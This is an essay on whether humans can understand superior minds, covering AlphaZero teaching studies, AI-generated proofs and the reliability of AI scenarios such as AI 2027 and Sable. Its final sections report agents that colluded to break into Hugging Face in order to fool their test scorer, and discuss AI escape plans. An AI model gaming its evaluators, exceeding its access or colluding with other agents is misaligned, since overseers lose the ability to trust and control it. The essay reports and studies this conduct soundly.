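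Deutsch distinguishes prediction from explanation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined that aliens gave us an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but explain nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and design a better one. So he also has to claim that the human ability to create explanations is universal, as the ability to run programs is. The second half of his argument is meant to rule out explanations that humans can't create, but it moves too quickly from "inexplicable to us" to "inexplicable". McGinn, for example, believes that consciousness has a natural explanation but doubts that our minds can form it.

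Nagel's nine-year-olds are also a problem for Deutsch. They can follow written instructions, so with enough paper they could run any program, but that doesn't seem to mean they could come to understand general relativity. A defender of Deutsch could reply that they would eventually understand it, given good teachers and a way to look up whatever they forget. This isn't absurd, since relativity is hard partly because it requires keeping many things in mind at once. The dispute is then about how much a limited mind can come to understand with patience and good tools.

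The philosopher Donald Davidson challenged the idea of radically alien thought in a different way. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that if a mind had concepts wholly different from ours, we could never translate its language. To interpret a stranger's speech, we assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings and match her sentences to the circumstances in which she says them. If this failed completely, we would have no reason to think her noises were speech at all.

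Davidson also considered a chain of translations in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. One answer is that she could tell us. If she had been reliable about everything we could check, we would have some reason to believe her about the rest.

Davidson's argument is strongest when applied to minds that share nothing with us, but the nine-year-olds share a great deal with us. They would have plenty of evidence that our talk about Maxwell's equations was speech, since we also talk about things they understand, such as breakfast, and the radios we build work. Davidson thought that even a partial failure of translation couldn't clearly establish a difference in concepts, because an interpreter can always attribute the failure to a difference in beliefs.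 He may be right about how to describe the gap, but the nine-year-olds still wouldn't understand the equations. Nagel makes this point by imagining that one of them becomes a philosopher and wonders whether there are things his kind could never understand. If a nine-year-old Davidson told him that the idea made no sense, that Davidson would be wrong.

### Knowing without grasping

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's argument conflates two meanings of "understand". In one sense, people understand part of the world when they have an accurate, connected account of it. In the other, they understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them. People can have the second kind of understanding without the first, as astronomers did when they fully grasped Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the reverse is also possible. Physicists can use the equations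 of quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately, even if nobody can intuitively grasp how a particle could be in two places at once.

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish *representational closure*, a permanent inability to produce a true theory of something, from *psychological closure*, a permanent inability to find that theory intuitive. McGinn claims that humans are representationally closed with respect to consciousness, but his evidence is that the problem is bewildering ("the head spins in theoretical disarray"). Vlerick and Boudry reply that this is evidence only of psychological closure. People also found it counterintuitive that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space, yet scientists established both. Vlerick and Boudry conclude only that McGinn hasn't shown that anything is representationally closed to us, not that nothing is.

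Once these two senses are separated, the philosophers disagree about less than it first appears. They can all accept that people can have accurate theories they find baffling, and McGinn himself accepts that we have access to the stranger parts of modern physics. They can also all accept that an unaided person couldn't follow everything in a lifetime. McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether the human ability to form concepts has a fixed range, or whether each new concept puts further ones within reach. The many concepts people have acquired in the last five hundred years, such as the electromagnetic field, don't settle this, because we would expect the same if our range were limited and we hadn't yet reached its edge. Nagel and Davidson disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of truths that we could never recognise.

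Neither dispute has much bearing on what a particular person can learn from a particular superior mind. An explanation that would take her ten thousand years to absorb is useless to her, even though it is open to her in Deutsch's sense. Experience with actual systems can show how much people manage to understand in the time they have, but it can't settle whether anything is beyond human understanding in principle.

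### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Players could soon train at home with programs of similar strength and see superior play in any position they chose.

In "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" (*PNAS*, 2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves played by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also departed more often from sequences that earlier players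 had used, and their new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

The study is large enough to be good evidence that people can learn from a superior player, but it is weaker evidence that they understand what they have learned. The club player predicted the grandmaster's rook move from habit, without knowing the reason for it. A professional could similarly memorise the first dozen moves a program recommends, and her score would rise whether or not she knew what the moves were for.

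### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A chess experiment came closer to testing understanding. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and humans didn't, then tried to teach them to some of the world's strongest players. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without studying human games.

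AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, so that a position can contain more or less of it. To find these directions, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They searched for the simplest direction that separated the preferred sequence from the others at every step. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, in order to find concepts it had learned near the end of its training.

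This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if teaching it to a weaker version of AlphaZero improved that version's play in positions it hadn't seen, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They dropped the 27.1 per cent that AlphaZero's patterns did not reconstruct more accurately, which left about seventeen of every thousand original candidates.

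Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought the weaker network to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of training through self-play. For a neural network, at least, learning an idea from a teacher can take far less training than discovering it.

Four grandmasters took part in the human experiment. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main lines of play, but without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

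| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck alone would probably not produce a rise that large. But the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

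The players' comments are at least as informative as their scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a sensible square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. In one important line, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained, in his own words, how the advanced pawn would help White to attack. He had found none of AlphaZero's moves in his first four puzzles on this concept, but found two in the next four.

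The teaching didn't always work. Another concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. A grandmaster found the right move in one of the first puzzles, though he missed some of the follow-up. In a later puzzle, he rejected AlphaZero's move because he thought Black could hold on to the extra material. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues speculate that familiar strategies influenced the players' decisions even when they had learned the concept.

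The study gives good reason to think that the best human players can learn some ideas beyond current human chess. It can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn, since the researchers chose ones that a weaker player could learn. The 97.6 per cent they discarded doesn't measure how many ideas humans can't learn either, because many of those candidates may not have been useful ideas. The pupils were also among the best in the world, and a club player who saw the same lines might not have known which moves mattered.

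### Checking a proof and following it

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it as the week's big news in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). In September, 25 Fields medallists had already objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks, in a declaration that Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, the medallists wrote that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight", and that rushed announcements left no time to isolate the new ideas.

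People can understand a proof to very different degrees. Take the claim that *n*⁴ + 4 is never prime when *n* is a whole number greater than 1. One line is enough to prove it:

*n*⁴ + 4 = (*n*² + 2*n* + 2)(*n*² − 2*n* + 2)

To check the line, someone only has to multiply out the brackets, and a computer can do this without any information about prime numbers. To follow the proof, she also has to see that both brackets are whole numbers greater than 1, so *n*⁴ + 4 always has smaller factors. When *n* is 10, for example, 10,004 is 122 × 82. She may still have no idea how anyone thought of those brackets. To understand that, she would need to notice that *n*⁴ + 4 is 4*n*² less than (*n*² + 2)², and that 4*n*² is itself a square, so the number is a difference between two squares, like 9,991.

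Computers have made it much easier to check a proof, even one far beyond anyone's ability to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical rules. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code and had "full confidence" in the result. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person about 24 years.

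That figure overstates how long an explanation would have to be, because formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians normally skip. But even if a written version needed only one line for every hundred lines of code, it would fill more than 4,000 pages. People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't follow the proof. This resembles the situation Vlerick and Boudry describe, in which we have an accurate account but can't understand it, except that nobody has shown that people will never understand this proof.

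It isn't entirely new, either. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points to the classification of finite simple groups. That proof took human mathematicians several decades and fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces. If a group can do this, the understanding exists even though no one member has all of it.

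A reader can also end up following a different proof from the one a computer has checked. On 8 September, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, together with a version in Lean, which a computer had checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. The difference was small for the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version established a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis.

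People can also know exactly what a proof establishes before they have followed it. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three of the statements. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computer scientists had widely assumed that any method must take time that grows exponentially with *n*, with an exponent of at least some fixed fraction of *n*. In *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, Scott Aaronson (2026) gave the new method's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) just after his students told him about it. Here the fraction is 1/√log *n*, which eventually falls below any fixed value, but so slowly that it is still about 0.27 with a million statements.

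The model found its proof on 16 October and verified it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI released it on 26 October, and a group led by Ryan Williams of MIT and two of the computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to examine it. The computer had finished checking the proof before most experts could begin to follow it. They may not find it impossibly foreign, since they have studied 3-SAT for decades and probably have many of the concepts they need, as the grandmasters did in chess. A simpler version of the proof would be good evidence that they had succeeded, because simplifying a proof normally requires knowing which parts do the work and which can go. (It would be weaker evidence if an AI had done most of the simplifying.)

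Mathematicians have usually taken a long time to reach that point. The medallists' declaration, printed in Romanian in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, describes how mathematicians used to digest the solution of a famous problem through a long series of conferences, discussions and simplifications. Specialists took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. A few months of difficulty with the Navier–Stokes paper therefore does not show that people will never understand it.

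The quantity of new mathematics is a more immediate obstacle. By Enter.co's count, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single day in October, and Aaronson wrote that he and his colleagues were struggling "to digest the previous courses" as new ones arrived. Some proofs weren't public. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, only to a committee of five physicists. None of this is evidence for McGinn's kind of closure, because time and access would remove these obstacles.

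### How anyone would have found it

AI proofs have so far done little to help people understand how anyone would have thought of them. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* notes that the OpenAI paper on Navier–Stokes contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin compared getting a solution this way to flying to the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

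Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* makes a more precise complaint about a different proof. Yuen, an expert on quantum computing, found that the proof explained routine preliminaries at length but introduced its crucial idea, a way of aligning a set of quantum states, deep in the fourth section as though it were obvious. He followed the argument well enough to say which idea mattered most, though he hoped to understand some of the calculations better. He couldn't learn from the write-up where that idea had come from. He thought a few more prompts would have improved the write-up, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty lay in the writing.

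In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people gain by searching for themselves. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He looked at the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), hoping to see why none after the first was itself a cube. The differences between those differences were 6, 12, 18, which go up by 6 each time. He then discovered that repeated differences of *n*th powers always end in a constant, *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. He didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. Someone who reads that the third differences of cubes are constant can check it in a minute without learning why anyone would take differences.

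Gowers nevertheless disagrees with the medallists' view that understanding is the primary goal. He thinks mathematicians range from those who want to understand in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. The other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists that knowing a theorem is true differs from knowing why, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results. The mathematician William Thurston took the medallists' side three decades earlier, in a passage that Collas (2026) quotes: "What we are producing is human understanding." They disagree about what mathematics is for, but all of them accept that someone can have a correct answer without understanding it.

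Gowers also leads a group in Cambridge that had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans find proofs. He still considers the study of human methods worthwhile, but language models learned to prove such theorems without using the group's insights. So a mathematician who wants to know how an AI found a proof can't assume that the AI found it the way she would have.

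She might not learn much from the records either. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Even two thousand agents would together have done about twenty years of continuous work. A complete log would show which attempts succeeded, and a patient reader could perhaps find where the decisive idea first appeared, but she might still not see why it was sensible to try it.

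Mathematicians usually work out a route by which a person could have reached the idea. Rewriting *n*⁴ + 4 as a difference of two squares is such a route, and it is useful to a student whether or not the first person to prove the result took it. The grandmaster did something similar when he explained why White's bishop should provoke the pawn. His reasons were good and helped him find better moves, but he had to supply them himself because he had only a sequence of moves from AlphaZero.

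## Stories and scenarios as evidence about advanced AI

People who want to know what a future AI would do often start from a story, because they can't study its behavior the way grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. These stories include films, novels and scenarios, which are detailed accounts of a possible future meant to aid forecasting. A story can alert people to a possibility they had missed, but it can also make an outcome seem more likely without giving them any reason to think so.

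### Fiction as a sample of cases

When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people usually asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he observes that they treat the story as a historical case, as if people on some other planet had built a very clever machine and a war had followed. They don't treat it as prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. The war would be worth knowing about if it had happened, but a screenwriter made it up and could have made up something else.

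Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence about real technology. Someone had argued that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, perhaps because of what he believed about technology and perhaps because a more powerful character would have spoiled the plot.

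A novel is some evidence of what its author believes, which is worth knowing if the author is well informed. But authors also have to entertain people. Bostrom pointed out that films don't show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. This may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat the robots, but it wouldn't be entertaining.

Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for such distortions isn't enough, because a storyteller has to choose specific details where a forecaster can say "I don't know". He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

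Starting from a story also skips most of the work of forecasting, which is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures. Picking out one would take ten yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the number remaining. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as if she already had eight of those answers and only four futures remained. She may then weigh the evidence for and against *The Matrix* carefully, without noticing that she never had a reason to set aside the other 1,020.

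### Why detail convinces

Stories can also mislead people who know the stories are invented, because added detail often makes a prediction sound more likely, but can never make it more probable. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause, since the second includes the first.

Tversky and Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion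 and suspension together. (These averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.) The group given the longer story rated it more than three times as likely as the other group rated its ending alone.

No single forecaster contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded some of them of a danger they had overlooked, which would make the higher estimate better informed. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. But people make the same mistake when they see both versions. In October 1980, 93 people ranked the likelihood of possible outcomes if Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72 per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Borg had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, so a description in which he won sounded more like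 him.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a businessman convicted of smuggling, and asked them to rank what a police investigation might conclude. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. In another group's list, he had done so to stop the employee from talking to the police, and this version ranked higher. It was less probable, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason, such as revenge. *Conjunction Fallacy*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies the Istanbul result to futurists and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

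Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Students who also had to explain the victory were no more affected than those who only pictured it, so the change doesn't seem to have come from thinking of reasons. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record.

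Repeatedly imagining an emotional event can make it seem more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine encounters with people they knew. Unpleasant encounters that the students had imagined four times that day scored 2.77 out of 5 for plausibility, while those they had imagined once scored 2.27. Pleasant encounters rose from 2.47 to 2.81, and neutral ones hardly changed. Repetition only made the unpleasant encounters seem about as plausible as the neutral ones, and an unpleasant encounter with a friend is very different from human extinction. Still, someone who reads several frightening stories about AI has reason to wonder how much of her alarm comes from repeatedly picturing the same ending.

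Multiplying the probabilities is a partial remedy, as with the fictional mastermind's six-step plan. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). In a hundred imagined futures, the first step happens in 80, the first two in 64, the first three in 51, and all ten in only 11. Tversky and Kahneman found that people do better when they count cases like this. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many men out of a hundred, only 25 per cent did.

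However, 11 per cent is the probability of the story, not of its ending, which could be much more likely because other routes may lead to it. The same numbers can also support the opposite conclusion. If there are ten independent safeguards, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding, and disaster follows if any of them fails, then all ten hold only 11 per cent of the time and the chance of disaster is 89 per cent. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe from AI is about which of these calculations resembles the real situation. Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that the second does, because many separate things have to go right. But if one careless company were responsible for all ten safeguards, they would tend to hold or fail together, and the chance of disaster could be close to 20 per cent.

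### What a workable plan would prove

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. Suppose the club player studies a position from one of the grandmaster's games and finds a way for him to force checkmate in three moves. She then knows he could win, because he could at least play those moves. People reason about AI in the same way. If a human can devise a workable plan for an AI to escape its makers' control, a superior mind in the same position could do at least as well. This lower-bound inference sets a minimum on what the superior mind could achieve, but no maximum.

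The inference depends on the plan being workable, and a story can easily hide a plan's flaws. Unlike the club player, who can check every reply her opponent might make, a scenario writer can't check everything that might happen in the real world, and she decides what happens in the story. If her AI talks a bank into moving a fortune, readers learn only that she could imagine a bank falling for it. A real bank might have a rule she has never heard of that would block the transfer. To support the inference, she would need evidence from outside the story, such as information from the bank's security staff or an experiment in which someone tried the same trick.

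The AI must also be able to carry out the plan. A plan that requires a person's hands, travel abroad and five years of effort may not work for a program that its owners restart every evening. Even if an AI could carry out a plan, that doesn't show it would want to.

Even when the plan would work, it doesn't show which plan the superior mind would choose. The grandmaster may see a checkmate in two, or a quieter move that wins without risk, so the club player still has Vingean uncertainty about his move. If she changes the position so that her own three-move checkmate no longer works, she loses her proof that he could win, but she hasn't shown that he can't. Similarly, designing a defence against the plan in a story doesn't show that the superior mind would fail. Failing to think of any plan shows even less, because the superior mind is supposed to find plans that people miss.

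### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the United States races against China and the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

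*AI 2027* calls its scenario a best guess, but it also calls the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It says the attempt is still worthwhile because writing out a whole future raises questions and connections that are otherwise easy to miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) add in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they deliberately filled the scenario with predictions that could prove false, so that they could later compare the pace of AI progress with the story's.

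The title *AI 2027* misled some readers about the date. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate programming, and Kokotajlo has said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. These statements are compatible. Someone could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, each of the next five years 12 per cent, and everything after that the remaining 20 per cent. Then 2027 would be the most likely single year, but automation would have an 80 per cent chance of coming later.

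The psychologist Gary Marcus compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller and dismissed its narrative as science fiction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports a more specific objection from Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks. He thinks AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia, which a story can leave out, will delay complete social change.

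The most damaging criticism of AI 2027 concerned the calculations behind its story. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal examined its model of when AI would automate programming, which was based on the length of the tasks AI could complete. In one important version, each doubling of this length took less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings fits into 40 months. Such a curve predicts automation within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the date comes mostly from the assumption about doublings. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that a graph the AI 2027 team had shared also contained an error.

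The authors accepted some of these criticisms and later built a new model. They had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which is a good way to find out whether critics have a more plausible future in mind. But any story with that much detail is improbable, even if it is the best anyone has written.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. The book's middle chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers set it to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable escapes their control, secretly gathers money and human helpers, and eventually causes human extinction.

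The story gives readers one definite route to picture, but the authors don't claim that events will happen this way. They think the ending is easy to predict and the route to it very hard, much as a club player expects to lose to Deep Blue without knowing how. They expect a real superintelligence to find a better route than the one in the story.

This position is consistent, but it means the story adds little support to the prediction. The case for the ending has to come from the rest of the book, which argues that AI companies can't control what their systems will want, and that a superintelligence would have reasons to remove humans no matter what it wanted. Sable's success could at most establish a lower bound, and only if its plan would work. A reader who cites Sable in an argument about real AI as though the story had happened makes the same mistake Yudkowsky made about Tunç.

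Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument relies on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly, which the authors do little to defend. If progress is gradual, people can learn from mistakes made with weaker systems. Max Harms, who works at the research institute that Soares leads, replied that the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. The authors think that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system strong enough to defeat the people overseeing it, and that methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one.

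Collier and Harms disagree about how much people could learn from the weaker systems. The story can't help settle this, because how much Sable's makers learn is invented. The reply also makes the story less representative of the argument. If the danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump, readers need to see how it would arise after years of warning, which a plot about a surprise doesn't show.

Events can't easily prove the story wrong either, because it has no dates and its authors expect the real route to be different. AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, as they do in the story's opening, but that isn't evidence for its ending.

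### Scenarios and the record

Kokotajlo had posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and did the same for each later year. He intended to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but he posted only the years up to 2026.

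When Kokotajlo and his co-authors introduced *AI 2027*, they said the earlier scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful. They credited it with predicting that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps, that companies would use more computing power on each answer, that single training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. Jonny Spicer also checked its claims about 2022 to 2024 one by one and judged most of them at least partly right.

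Most of these successful predictions were about trends in how companies build AI, which a well-informed person could have extended from what was already happening in 2021. Predicting the chip controls is more impressive, because they required a government to make a particular decision. Some of the scenario's other predictions were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, including separate ones for the Western left and the Western right, but the internet has not divided that completely.

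Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment of *AI 2027* covers its predictions for 2025. These are some of them:

| Type of claim | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The best score on a standard programming test rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Trend | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Trend | The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
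| Kind of behaviour | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but the agents struggle to gain widespread use | Correct |
| Kind of behaviour | Coding agents work more like employees and take instructions through Slack or Teams | They became more independent, but people didn't use them especially often through Slack or Teams |

Overall, they estimated that the measurable trends had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. At the 65 per cent pace, events that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication, around the end of 2027. Events it places in December 2027 would happen in the first half of 2029.

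The forecasters judged most of their own predictions about kinds of behaviour to be on pace. Such predictions are easier to get right than numerical ones. The scenario said, for example, that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which is true of most new technology. A prediction of an 85 per cent programming score leaves much less room for generous marking.

There is little evidence so far about the scenario's more dramatic events. For example, nobody can yet check the prediction that China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. AI 2027 states that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it.

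The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030". In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines shortened slightly again in August.

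They changed much more in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

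Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, the story was closer to events than the newer model was. This is only weak evidence in favour of stories, since as recently as February the group had also considered AI's contribution to research to be behind the scenario's pace. METR's estimate is also rough. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and at the low end the lead over the scenario could disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should become shorter, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

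### Did anyone foresee the motives?

A scenario can correctly predict what AI systems will do but be wrong about why. An incident in July 2026 made it possible to check both. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep apart, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and what seemed to motivate them.

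Most of the AI agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack wanted to learn more about the automated scorer for their test so that they could find ways to fool it. They already had a way to get the answers, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had done so properly. The obvious explanation had been that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI initially gave this explanation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported, and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, believed it too. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists it among five things she had been very wrong about.

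Cotra was also surprised by how the agents treated one another. Some were willing to risk failing their own tasks so the group could learn something, often after other agents pressed them to. Many helped with projects that did nothing for their own results. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found this preference for collective efforts over individual goals one of the most striking parts of the report.

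Mowshowitz had the opposite reaction. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he calls the agents' behaviour "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than even he had considered. Decision theorists had argued that agents who reason alike have reason to cooperate, because each can expect the others to decide as it does. The agents also sought knowledge and capabilities that would be useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence suggests.

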